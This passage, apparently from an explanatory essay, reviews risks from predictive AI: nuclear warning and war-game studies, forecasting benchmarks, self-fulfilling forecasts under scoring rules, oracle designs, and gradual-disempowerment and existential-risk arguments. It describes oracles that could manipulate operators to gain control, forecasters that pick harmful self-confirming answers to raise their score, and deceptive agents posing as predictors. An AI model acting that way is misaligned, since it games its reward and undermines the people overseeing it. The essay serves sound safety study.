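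Researchers can repeat such experiments many times and see how a model's choices change when they add a deadline or change the opponent. But the results don't measure how likely a real war is. The models were playing a game in which nobody would die, and the list of available actions may have influenced what they did. A real leader also has advisers, allies and officers who might refuse an order. People playing war games use nuclear weapons too, so researchers would have to compare models with people playing under the same rules to learn whether models are more dangerous.

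The results are more relevant to models used as advisers. If a model rarely suggests concessions, a president who asks it for options may not see one that could end the crisis. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) tests models on arms control and nuclear proliferation as well as escalation, which should give a broader picture of their advice.

### Whether better predictions make war less likely

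Many wars start partly because leaders misjudge each other, and better predictions could prevent some of those mistakes. Satellite data ended the 1979 alarm, and a spy's accurate report gave East German officials a reason to stay calm in 1983. AI could compare data from many sensors in seconds, leaving leaders more of their ten minutes to think. It could also detect that an adversary's troop movements match last year's exercise.

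Better predictions can also frighten the other side. Soviet commanders learned through a spy ring how well the United States could track their submarines, and the board thought this probably made them doubt that the submarines would survive an attack. In a 2018 RAND report, Edward Geist and Andrew Lohn argued that if AI could predict where a country's submarines and mobile missile launchers were hiding, that country might feel pressure to use them before losing them. They added that merely believing an adversary had such a system could create the same pressure. More accurate warning of an attack is therefore much safer than more accurate targeting of an adversary's nuclear forces, though the same satellites and software may help with both.

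Accuracy also can't remove all uncertainty about what an opponent intends, especially when its leaders haven't decided. The board recommended that intelligence analysts present several explanations instead of a single forecast, and weigh each by how likely it is and how much damage would follow from wrongly rejecting it. In 1984, analysts might reasonably have thought that Soviet talk of war was probably propaganda, but even a 20% chance that it reflected real fear would have been a good reason to make military exercises less provocative. An AI system that reported only the most likely explanation would have left out the possibility of real fear.

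### Keeping people in control of nuclear weapons

In 2022 the United States, Britain and France each committed to keeping humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should make those decisions. Russia had made no comparable public commitment by then. The existing commitments are political statements rather than treaties and include no inspections.

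Most of the commitments concern the final decision. A country could honour them while letting AI determine which signals count as an attack, how likely the attack is to be real and which responses the leader sees first. A president with eight minutes to decide and a screen showing a 97% chance of attack would formally be in control but have little basis for disagreeing with the estimate. The 2022 US policy is stronger because it also requires human involvement in actions critical to informing the president's decision.

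Governments could also require confirmation from two kinds of sensor that don't share software, and show leaders the raw data alongside any estimate. They could plant false warnings in exercises to find out how often officers catch them, as airports test screeners with fake images of weapons. Countries could adopt these measures without a treaty, but proving to a rival that they had done so would be much harder, because no government is likely to let foreign inspectors examine its nuclear warning software.

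## What could go wrong with a very capable predictor

Some researchers think advanced AI would be safer if it only answered questions, partly because people would decide whether and how to use its answers. They call such a system an oracle. It couldn't send emails, spend money or control machines. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues explain in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) that an oracle forecasts without pursuing goals of its own, so it could be safer than AI that acts and still be useful. Its task also looks easier to specify. Someone who tells an AI agent to run a company has to think of everything it mustn't do along the way, whereas people can check a forecast against what happened.

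An oracle still affects the world through its answers. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, worry that a sufficiently clever one could trick or persuade its operators into giving it more control. Even an oracle that isn't trying to escape poses a less dramatic problem. If it is rewarded for accuracy, it may do best by giving answers that come true because people act on them.

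### How good AI forecasters are

People already act on AI forecasts. According to The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*, customers of the forecasting company Mantic use its predictions when they trade, and Mantic has also worked for the British government.

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. The human forecasts date from 2024, so the comparison relies on an extrapolation that gets less reliable over time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, which isn't how they normally work. Good Judgment sells superforecasts, so it has an interest in the result,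 but the objection is reasonable.

It also raises the possibility that the AI systems are mostly copying the market prices they are shown. An earlier model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. Dominus (2026), a pseudonymous forum writer, calculated that, as of August, no ForecastBench entrant had reliably beaten the market price. The entrants included superforecasters, so this result doesn't show that people forecast better than AI systems.

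Live contests avoid the problem of old human forecasts. In September 2026 an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup, a forecasting competition, for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth. The people who enter aren't necessarily the world's best forecasters (Hindustan Times, *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*). Metaculus runs a stricter test, in which ten professional forecasters compete as a team against the ten best bots. The professionals led by 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025. By summer 2026 their lead was 0.26 points, which could easily be chance (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). Four of the professionals still beat every individual bot.

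AI forecasts about as well as experts on questions that resolve within months. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* lists harder tasks on which AI is unproven, including forecasting decades ahead and predicting what would happen if a government adopted a given policy. Governments would probably most want a very capable predictor for questions like these.

### When the disaster is easier to predict

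Suppose an oracle publishes the chance of a run on a bank. If it publishes anything below 60%, depositors stay fairly calm and the real chance is 20%. If it publishes 60% or more, they panic and the real chance is 95%. Forecasts of 20% and 95% are therefore both self-confirming.

The oracle's developers reward it with a standard formula, the quadratic score:

score = 2 × (probability it gave to what happened) − (sum of the squares of all its probabilities)

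This is a proper scoring rule, which means that a forecaster who can't affect the outcome gets the best average score by reporting what it really believes. When a forecast is self-confirming, the average score works out as the sum of the squared probabilities:

- publishing 20% earns 0.2² + 0.8² = 0.68
- publishing 95% earns 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905

An oracle that maximises its score publishes 95%, and the bank probably fails. The forecast is honest, and about 95% of the oracle's 95% forecasts come true. The oracle also has no aim of harming the bank. If panic caused a run only 70% of the time, publishing 70% would score only 0.58, so the same oracle would publish the harmless forecast.

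The score therefore rewards predictable outcomes, whether they are good or bad. An abandoned city is easier to predict than a busy one, but a peaceful country is also easier to predict than one in a civil war. There is no general reason to expect the most predictable future to be the worst, but no reason to expect it to be acceptable either. If many governments trusted an oracle, the futures it could bring about through its predictions might include some very bad ones.

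### Why a better score doesn't solve it

The oracle in the example at least tells the truth, but an oracle often has an incentive not to. Proper scoring rules rest on the assumption that the forecaster can't influence the event, which *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) traces to a 1956 paper by McCarthy. Oesterheld and colleagues worked out what happens when that assumption fails.

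They use a bank example too. If the published chance of a run is p, the real chance is

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

The self-confirming forecasts of the bank's failure are 10%, 60% and 90%. Under the quadratic score, 10% and 90% tie at 0.82, so the score doesn't distinguish between a bank that will probably survive and one that will probably fail. The oracle gets the highest average score, 0.892, by publishing 100%, even though that forecast is false and raises the real chance of failure to 94.6%.

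A scoring rule is strictly proper if only the honest forecast gets the top score when forecasts don't influence outcomes. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that when forecasts do influence outcomes, every such rule in some situations gives the top score to a forecast that isn't self-confirming, even when exactly one self-confirming forecast exists. If people's responses vary smoothly with the forecast and no particular response is unusually likely, the best-scoring forecast is almost never self-confirming, except possibly when it gives some outcome a probability of 0% or 100%.

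For questions with two possible outcomes, the researchers found a partial remedy. If a forecast's influence on the outcome has a known limit, some scoring rule will keep the best-scoring forecast as close to the truth as desired. The drawback is that the rewards are extremely uneven. The researchers compare it to paying a human expert millions of dollars for accuracy when the chance is near two thirds and a few cents when it is near one half. They also proved that any rule with this guarantee has the same drawback. And if several forecasts are self-confirming, the rule still gives the best score to either the highest or the lowest of them.

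With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can provide such a guarantee. Some error remains, and when the forecaster's influence is small, the error grows at least in proportion to it. In 948 simulated cases with five outcomes, the straight-line distance between the best-scoring forecast and the true probabilities averaged 0.10. The simulations used randomly generated responses, so they don't show how large the error would be for real banks or elections.

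*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) identifies a simple class of scoring rules that discourages manipulation on yes-or-no questions in a model that includes audits. The audits may be hard to carry out if the oracle knows more than its auditors.

### Scoring only the answers nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke take a different approach, which they call a counterfactual oracle. They assume the worst, that the oracle is extremely intelligent and wants to escape. It works like this:

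1. The oracle writes down its answer before anyone can see it.
2. A random process occasionally hides the answer from everyone for good. An automatic system then waits to see what happens and rewards the oracle for accuracy.
3. Otherwise, the oracle gets no reward and is switched off, and only then do people read the answer.

An answer that people read can never earn anything, so manipulating them is pointless. If F is the quantity to forecast and E is the event that the answer stays hidden, the best answer is

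E(F | E)

the expected value of F in a world where nobody reads the forecast.

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) points out that people who ask about future risks often hope the answer will prove false because people act on it. But when people want an accurate forecast, their reaction to it can make it badly wrong. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 imaginary companies. When people read a forecast, the company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the forecast. If a company would have made 6 without a published forecast, publishing a forecast of 6 raised its profit to 7.8. The network's error fell to zero when its forecasts were hidden, but not when they were published.

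The design has other drawbacks. If 1% of answers are hidden, the oracle learns from only that 1% of questions, and people have to manage without forecasts for them. People also can't ask a second oracle the same question, because the first would then predict a world in which they read the second one's answer. The automatic scoring system must also be impossible to manipulate.

Forecasting what would happen if the answer stayed hidden removes the predictor's incentive to cause a bank run, but publishing the forecast can still cause one. Suppose depositors would panic if they saw no forecast, so the predictor puts the chance of a run at 95%. Publishing that forecast would confirm their fears, whereas publishing 20% would have calmed them and also been accurate.

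Armstrong and O'Rourke's second design limits the oracle to a short list of answers that people have judged safe, such as "yes" and "no". This makes it hard for the oracle to persuade anyone of anything. But people do read these answers, so a stock tip can still come true because people act on it. Several short answers can also combine into a dangerous long one. For example, two oracles that each choose among 32 messages can together send any of 1,024.

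### Asking for a paper from the future

A language model is a kind of predictor, since its basic training rewards it for predicting text. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger and colleagues, 2023) considers how to get useful work from such a model by choosing what it should predict. For example, a researcher might ask it to continue a document that begins like a brilliant AI safety paper from 2035. Hubinger and colleagues think this approach is the safest known way to get human-level and slightly superhuman work from AI, provided the model is a predictor and not a deceptive agent imitating one.

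The danger is that the most likely author of the paper might be another AI. Suppose the model thinks there is a 5% chance that a malign superintelligence exists in 2035. Such an AI would produce a paper this good half the time, while people working without it would do so one time in 1,000. Given that the paper exists, the chance that the malign AI exists is

(0.05 × 0.5) / (0.05 × 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.001) ≈ 96%

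An accurate predictor would then write what the malign AI would have written, which could include hidden flaws or attempts to manipulate the reader. If the request had been for an ordinary paper that people write just as often, the chance would have stayed at 5%.

Asking for better work usually means asking about a less likely world, which raises this risk. Hubinger and colleagues still think the method can do much better than hoping for a good outcome, as long as the model assigns a fairly low probability to a malign superintelligence already existing. Researchers could also specify that people wrote the paper, though they would have to rely on the model to treat that as true.

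### Scientist AI

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio and colleagues, 2025) instead proposes building a predictor, called Scientist AI, from scratch. One part would come up with theories that explain the data, and another would use those theories to answer questions.

The system would consider several theories at once. Suppose it gives a 70% probability to a theory on which some action has a 1% chance of causing serious harm, and 30% to a theory on which the chance is 40%. It should then estimate the chance of harm as 0.7 × 1% + 0.3 × 40%, or 12.7%, whereas a system that relied only on the most probable theory would estimate 1%.

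Bengio and colleagues want to use a very capable predictor to speed up science, help people build smarter AI safely, and block an AI agent's actions when they look too dangerous. To keep the predictor from trying to influence the world, they suggest a training objective that doesn't depend on real-world interactions, so the effects of its answers can't raise its reward. They also suggest restricting it to counterfactual questions, much as Armstrong and O'Rourke do.

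One objection is that anyone could turn such a system into an agent by repeatedly asking it which action is most likely to achieve a goal, carrying out that action and reporting the result. Gwern Branwen had already argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that agents would be more useful than question-answering systems, and so would tend to replace them. The guardrail partly answers this objection, since it is meant for a world in which other companies build agents anyway.

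Whenever the guardrail blocked an action, nobody would find out whether the action would have been harmful, just as a bank never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid. The guardrail could therefore gradually become too cautious without any evidence that this was happening, and a company losing money to false alarms would be tempted to switch it off.

### Seeking influence and stumbling into it

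An oracle asked for the probability that a bank will fail might work out that publishing 95% will cause a bank run, and publish that number to raise its score. Another oracle might publish 95% without knowing that it has readers, because its developers tried many versions and kept those that scored best. The bank fails in both cases, but only the first oracle would change its answer if it believed nobody would read it.

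*The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (Demski, 2019), an informal story about a prediction machine, connects oracles with "inner optimizers", parts of a trained system that pursue their own goals. A reply, *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)* (Maxwell, 2019), suggests that the machine might include the Predict-O-Matic in its model of the world without identifying it as itself. That would make deliberate manipulation less likely, but selection could still favour influential answers.

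Whether a predictor learns to steer outcomes depends on its training. Training on past events can't reward steering, because a new forecast can't change what has already happened. AI forecasting companies rely heavily on this kind of practice, running their systems on old questions with only the information available at the time. Oesterheld and colleagues show that training which treats the outcome as fixed at each step can still settle on a self-confirming forecast, but without favoring the most predictable one. The forecast it settles on depends on where it started, as it did for the newspaper whose forecasts frightened a bank's depositors.

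The experimental evidence for selection comes from simulations. Krueger and colleagues found that keeping the best-scoring copies of a model could favour copies that made their own later predictions easier, though the researchers had built that opportunity into the test. Armstrong and O'Rourke's network shows only that a simple system can learn from hidden answers. These experiments did not test whether a forecaster in commercial use chooses its answers for their effects.

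Even if developers train only on old questions, their customers may select for forecasters that influence events. If several companies publish live forecasts and investors keep paying the one with the best record, a company whose forecasts move markets has an advantage over an equally skilled one that nobody follows. A company could check for this by publishing a random half of its forecasts and sealing the rest until the events are over. If the published half turned out clearly more accurate, publishing those forecasts probably helped make them true.

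## Whether these harms could become existential

Most of the harms described so far ended. Share prices recovered after the flash crash, and Australia cancelled the Robodebt debts. Humanity could not recover from an existential catastrophe, so anyone who thinks predictive technologies could contribute to one has to explain why the damage would be permanent.

The philosopher Toby Ord thinks of an existential catastrophe as one decisive moment, not a series of events whose harm adds up. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) cites this view as an example of the decisive hypothesis, the claim that an existential catastrophe caused by AI would be one abrupt, large-scale event. In the best-known scenario of this kind, a superintelligent AI built to make paperclips kills everyone so that nobody can switch it off.

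Her alternative is the accumulative hypothesis, in which smaller harms build up before the final collapse. She compares it to climate change, where each emission seems minor.

The two hypotheses overlap because the accumulative one also ends with a sudden event. In a 2025 exchange about how humanity might survive AI, the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne point out that AI systems might gain power slowly and then destroy humanity all at once. The practical disagreement is about whether to watch the abilities of the most advanced AI or the condition of the society that uses many ordinary systems before such an event.

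### Four stages of a collapse

Kasirzadeh divides the route to collapse into four stages. The blackout of August 2003, which cut off power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada, is a good illustration of them:

1. **Perturbation.** Power lines in Ohio sagged into trees and switched off. The local control room's alarm software had failed, and so had a regional program that estimated the state of the grid from measurements, so operators didn't realise how serious the problem was.
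2. **Spread through networks.** The electricity shifted to other lines.
3. **Amplification.** Those lines overloaded and switched off too, which put more load on the rest.
4. **Transition.** Past a certain point, the grid broke up within minutes.

In an AI version of the blackout, one system's wrong output might become another's input, and the error could grow at each step. But the fourth stage of an existential catastrophe must also be irreversible, and the blackout was not, since engineers restored most of the power within about two days.

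The important idea is the threshold above which one failure can bring down a whole system. Suppose ten power lines share a city's supply equally, and each can carry 100 units. If each carries 80 and one fails, the other nine carry about 89 each and the city keeps its power. If each carries 92 and one fails, the other nine would have to carry about 102 each, so they all overload and the city loses power. The threshold is 90 units per line. If the load on each line rose gradually from 80 to 89, the city could still survive the loss of one line, but almost all its safety margin would be gone.

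An engineer can calculate that threshold, but nobody knows the equivalent for trust in elections or economic stability. Kasirzadeh leaves the thresholds for social harms to later work. Without them, her hypothesis is hard to test, because a society that hasn't collapsed might be far below the threshold or just below it. She answers the objection that the model is too complex to be useful by arguing that the complexity is realistic and helps show what to monitor. She also proposes computer simulations to refine the hypothesis. These are sensible research plans, but they are not yet evidence that society is near any threshold.

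### A collapse in 2040

Kasirzadeh's main illustration is a thought experiment set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% of people control over 70% of the world's wealth. The world economy has split into US-led and China-centred blocs. AI assistants tailor propaganda to each user, and people censor themselves because they assume they are being watched. Criminals control networks of hijacked devices (botnets), and small private labs use AI to design deadlier pathogens.

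An AI-driven cyberattack then shuts down power grids on three continents. Financial markets crash and riots break out. People have seen so many fakes that they don't know whom to believe, which makes it harder to restore order. Errors get worse in the AI systems that hospitals and communication networks use. Governments are too busy at home to cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

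Predictive technologies account for much of the background, including the personalised propaganda, surveillance and automated trading, but not for the cyberattack that starts the collapse. The pathogens make the world of 2040 sound more dangerous but play no part in the final sequence of events.

A defender could say that the trigger hardly matters, because a severe solar storm could also black out a fragile society. That is fair, but it makes the argument depend on prediction having made society much more fragile. The feed experiments found little or no effect on political attitudes, though they couldn't measure effects on a whole society.

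The bigger gap is that the scenario ends in worldwide disorder, with no explanation of why the survivors could never rebuild. The Black Death killed at least a third of Europe's population, and European civilisation recovered. Kasirzadeh replies that past societies were far less connected, and that Covid-19 shows how quickly a crisis in one region now reaches the rest. But fast spread doesn't make the damage permanent, and the world economy was larger in 2021 than before the pandemic. Connections also let countries send each other vaccines and money. A nuclear war during the disorder might make recovery impossible, but the argument would then depend mainly on nuclear weapons.

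### Making other dangers worse

In *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) treat today's AI as an existential risk factor rather than something that could end civilisation by itself. Ord uses the term for anything that makes an existential catastrophe more likely or weakens the response to one. The usual example is a war between great powers, which could lead to the use of nuclear or biological weapons.

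Several of their pathways begin with predictive technologies. In one, recommendation systems polarise voters, politicians become less willing to compromise, and the government handles a pandemic badly. In others, surveillance makes a lasting dictatorship easier to establish, and rivalry over AI makes nuclear war more likely and diverts money from other dangers. In their diagram, tension between states affects five of the six sources of existential risk, while surveillance affects only one. They warn that such comparisons are speculative because the diagram doesn't show how large each effect is.

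If a danger has probability R and a risk factor multiplies it by m, the factor adds

R × (m − 1)

Ord put the existential risk from nuclear war at about 1 in 1,000 over the next century. If polarised politics and faulty warning systems raised that risk by a tenth, they would add about 1 in 10,000.

This claim is much easier to defend than the accumulative hypothesis because it doesn't need an unknown threshold or a new way for civilisation to end. But Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen deliberately leave out most of AI's benefits, so they don't show that AI raises existential risk on balance. For example, the same methods that help a rumour spread during a pandemic could help forecast the next outbreak. Their paper also predates the large experiments on Facebook and Instagram, which found no significant effect on polarisation and so weaken one of the main links in their argument.

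### Institutions that no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how people could lose influence over their institutions, to the point of existential catastrophe, without a cyberattack, crash or hostile machine. People now influence institutions deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy, and also because institutions need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI replaces people in these roles, they lose the influence that comes from being needed, and their votes and purchases have less effect.

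In the United States, about 60% of GDP goes to workers, and consumer spending is about 70% of GDP. If companies replace most of their workers with AI, people have less to spend, and companies have less reason to make what people want. A government funded by taxes on AI profits has less need for educated, contented citizens. Its AI police wouldn't refuse orders, and its software might predict a protest early enough to prevent it.

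Culture could also drift. In the past, an ideology that badly harmed its followers tended to die out with them, but AI systems could keep spreading such an ideology even if no one followed it.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people may live comfortably but have little say over where society is going. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs even though the economy is growing. If people's incomes rose 2% a year while AI companies bid up the price of land and energy by 5% a year, then after 50 years people could afford less than a quarter as much of either as before.

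Kulveit and colleagues argue that voters who use the state to protect themselves may only move the problem from the economy to the state. If people without jobs live on government payments, they depend on a state that no longer needs them. Companies can also spend some of their profits from AI on lobbying against limits on it. A country that keeps people in charge may fall behind one that doesn't, so each has a reason to hand control to AI.

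Kulveit and colleagues' comparison with oil states is less secure. They point out that governments living on oil revenue can ignore their citizens. But Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo, in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), followed countries over long periods and found that growing reliance on oil and minerals didn't generally make them less democratic. Pensioners also have a great deal of political influence in many democracies, though they do little paid work. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that oil states still need human soldiers, and that pensioners are protected by younger voters who work and expect to grow old. If AI replaced nearly everyone, neither oil states nor pensioners would give us much reason to expect people to keep their political influence.

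A harder question for Kulveit and colleagues is why people with capable, loyal AI advisers would let themselves lose power, since an adviser could warn its user that a policy would leave people powerless in 20 years. They think obedient AI isn't enough to prevent this, because competition can push all companies in a bad direction even if each company's systems do exactly what it asks. That is plausible, but people have sometimes agreed to limit such competition, as with laws against child labour.

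The argument depends mainly on AI that can do almost any job, rather than on prediction alone. Hiring scores, credit scores, recommendation systems and predictive policing would help remove people from decisions, but they can't replace a workforce. *AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work* (2025) makes a related case about jobs, arguing that declining shared prosperity and impaired learning could polarise society and eventually lead to catastrophe. The paper compares this disruption with the industrial revolution, which caused great hardship but is also an example of societies adapting.

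### Concentrated power and lost skills

Dan Hendrycks and colleagues (2023) are more worried that someone will take control on purpose. A small group that used AI for persuasion, surveillance and weapons could rule without the millions of officials that earlier dictatorships needed. Dictatorships often weaken when the dictator dies, but an AI system could keep the regime in power. The rulers' moral views might also become fixed. Such systems, if built in the 1960s, might have preserved prejudices that few people questioned then.

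Enfeeblement occurs when people hand over so many tasks to AI that they can no longer run society without it. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists both enfeeblement and power concentration as accumulative risks.

The evidence so far suggests that surveillance can help a regime survive, but not that it can keep one in power for a thousand years. The evidence on lost skills is mixed and comes from single professions. For enfeeblement to be existential, people would have to lose the ability to grow food, generate electricity and treat disease, and be unable to relearn it from books or from communities that had kept it. Many people could die even if relearning were possible, because it could take years and people in a city can survive only days without clean water. But this would be catastrophic rather than existential if the survivors eventually recovered.

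### Comparing the pathways

Whether a harm could become existential depends on how many people it reaches, whether failures coincide, whether a fallback remains and whether anyone can reverse the damage.

Essential systems can be much more likely to fail together when they share a weakness. Suppose a country's power, banking, food distribution, communications and government each break down in 5% of years. If the breakdowns are independent, all five happen in the same year about once in 3 million years. Now suppose that in 1% of years, a fault in software they all use gives each an 80% chance of breaking down. All five then fail together about once in 300 years. Each system could still break down in 5% of years overall, so the danger would not be visible in each system's separate record.

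This table is a rough judgement of how the main pathways compare:

| Pathway | People affected | Do failures coincide? | Fallback | Can people reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation feeds | Billions | Partly, since platforms differ | Other media and personal contacts | Probably, but slowly |
| Shared scoring | Millions in one country | Yes, if they share a vendor | Human review, where it survives | Mostly, though not every loss |
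| Automated trading | Most people, indirectly | Yes, within minutes | Trading halts and central banks | Usually, in days or years |
| Political surveillance | One country's people | Not usually across rival states | Insiders and foreign rivals | Often, but perhaps after decades |
| Nuclear warning | Potentially everyone | Yes, if both sides launch | Officers and other sensors, for a few minutes | Not the deaths, though survivors might rebuild |
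| Gradual disempowerment | Potentially everyone | Yes, if countries compete | Less every year | Perhaps not |

The first four pathways could do severe harm but seem unlikely to be existential on their own. A false nuclear warning could lead to nuclear war, which would be much worse, though the weapons would do the damage. Gradual disempowerment is the only pathway in which the loss of fallbacks is the main process. It also has the least direct evidence, because no society has yet run without human workers.

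Combinations of harms are harder to judge. For example, a financial crash could bring an aggressive government to power just as its military officers come to trust a faulty warning system. Each added condition makes a particular scenario less likely, but many scenarios are possible, so the total risk is not necessarily small even if each one is improbable.

### Whether a warning would come in time

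Kate Vredenburgh, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, doubts that a serious accident would persuade governments to act on accumulative risks, as defenders of the decisive hypothesis sometimes hope. In *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle* (2025), she uses the 2008 financial crisis as her model. For years, banks held less and less cash in reserve. A bank that ran short could borrow from another, so small failures did not lead to stricter rules. Like the power grid with a load of 89, the banking system kept withstanding everyday events.

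She also thinks that the precautionary principle, which is roughly the rule of avoiding policies with a high enough chance of very serious harm, may fail here. Suppose a regulator blocks any AI system that adds more than 1 in 1,000 to the risk of catastrophe, and a company proposes one that adds 1 in 100,000. The regulator approves it and then 999 similar ones. Together they add about 1% to the risk, ten times the limit, although each approval followed the rule.

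Cappelen and colleagues agree that this is a political problem but don't think it defeats the principle. A regulator should also take into account that today's approval makes future ones more likely, since AI becomes harder to remove as more of society relies on it. At some point the total risk will exceed the limit, and the principle will then require a ban. This works in theory, but a regulator would have to know roughly where that point is, which the accumulative hypothesis doesn't specify.

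Vredenburgh makes the more practical suggestion of stress tests. Central banks have run these since 2008 to estimate whether banks would survive a sudden shock, and grid operators similarly check whether the grid could cope with losing any one line. A government could test whether its benefits offices would keep paying people if their software failed for a week. Such tests measure the safety margin directly, so they can find a problem before it causes a disaster.

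For slower changes, Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking AI's share of GDP, the share of major company decisions that AI makes, and the complexity of laws. They expect limits on AI's influence to be mostly stopgaps, because companies and countries would have strong reasons to get around them. They also say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the whole process. Kasirzadeh recommends a network of bodies that monitor different sectors and share their data, alongside central control of the most advanced AI.

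### Why the probabilities are so uncertain

Nobody can count how often predictive technologies have destroyed civilisation, so any probability has to come from a model or a guess. Cappelen and colleagues reason from the ways humanity might survive. Either technical limits prevent extremely powerful AI, or people ban it, or it turns out not to want to destroy humanity, or people can reliably detect and disable dangerous systems. If s₁ to s₄ are the chances that each of these saves humanity, given that the earlier ones have failed, then

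P(destruction) = (1 − s₁)(1 − s₂)(1 − s₃)(1 − s₄)

If each of the four ways to survive has a 40% chance of working, the chance that all four fail is about 13%. The philosopher Leonard Dung objected that the list leaves out other ways to survive, such as friendly AI systems restraining hostile ones. Adding a fifth way with a 40% chance reduces the result to about 8%. Cappelen and colleagues accept that their method gives an upper bound but doubt that it greatly overstates the risk.

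Vredenburgh's criticism would instead raise the estimate, because the systems already in use could keep weakening society even if AI stopped improving. If this left technical limits with only a 20% chance of saving humanity, the first estimate would rise from 13% to about 17%. Cappelen and colleagues reply that their model covers long periods, so AI that caused extinction over centuries would count as powerful enough to be dangerous. This keeps the model consistent, but it also means nobody could tell for centuries whether technical limits had saved humanity.

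The slow harms are hard to measure because it is difficult to tell cause from effect and because, as Li and colleagues point out, an average can hide a small group that suffers badly. They don't claim that all slow harms are as severe as existential threats.

### What should count as existential

Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp criticised the foundations of existential risk research in *Democratising Risk* (2021). Many definitions of existential risk refer to humanity's potential, but people disagree about what that potential is. Some researchers picture trillions of people living across the galaxy, while others would be content with a peaceful, sustainable Earth. Cremer and Kemp thought a small, unrepresentative group had built its own vision of the future into a supposedly neutral term. They wanted researchers to study how humanity might go extinct separately from which futures are worth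 having. They also wanted more attention to society's vulnerabilities, which fits well with the accumulative hypothesis.

Whether gradual disempowerment counts as an existential catastrophe depends on the definition. Ord's definition, unlike one based on extinction, can include an outcome in which people live long, comfortable lives but permanently lose control of the future. Vredenburgh raises the case in which people survive but their lives are permanently wretched, which Cappelen and colleagues had not included in their definition. They doubt this is likely, since AI systems competing with people for resources would probably not leave them even enough to live on.

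One response to Cremer and Kemp is that the case for preventing disasters doesn't need a grand vision of the future. Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley argue in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* (2023) that ordinary cost-benefit analysis, based on the interests of people alive now, already justifies spending much more on prevention. This is a good answer for extinction and nuclear war, but it is less helpful for a comfortable loss of control, because whether that is a disaster depends on what people value.

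### Whether the subject is a distraction

Some critics think that talk of existential risk draws attention away from the people AI is harming now. In June 2023, the AI researcher Timnit Gebru questioned how much serious attention such worries deserve. *Examining popular arguments against AI existential risk* (2026) calls this the Distraction Argument and analyses it alongside two others, including the Checkpoints for Intervention Argument, which holds that people will have chances to step in before a catastrophe. Vredenburgh's reasons for doubting that accidents give enough warning are also reasons to doubt that people would use those chances.

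Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested part of the distraction claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). In three survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, reading about existential threats made participants more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms such as bias and misinformation. This counts against a simple version of the claim, but a survey of the public can't measure whether discussion of existential risk takes up money and lawmakers' time that would otherwise go to present harms.

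Kasirzadeh hopes to reconcile people who focus on present harms with those who focus on existential risk by treating present harms as possible steps towards an existential catastrophe. This would give the two groups a reason to work together, and some measures, such as keeping a human fallback, address both concerns. But it could also make present harms seem important only if they might contribute to a collapse. Robodebt's victims, for example, deserved their money back whether or not the scheme made a collapse more likely.
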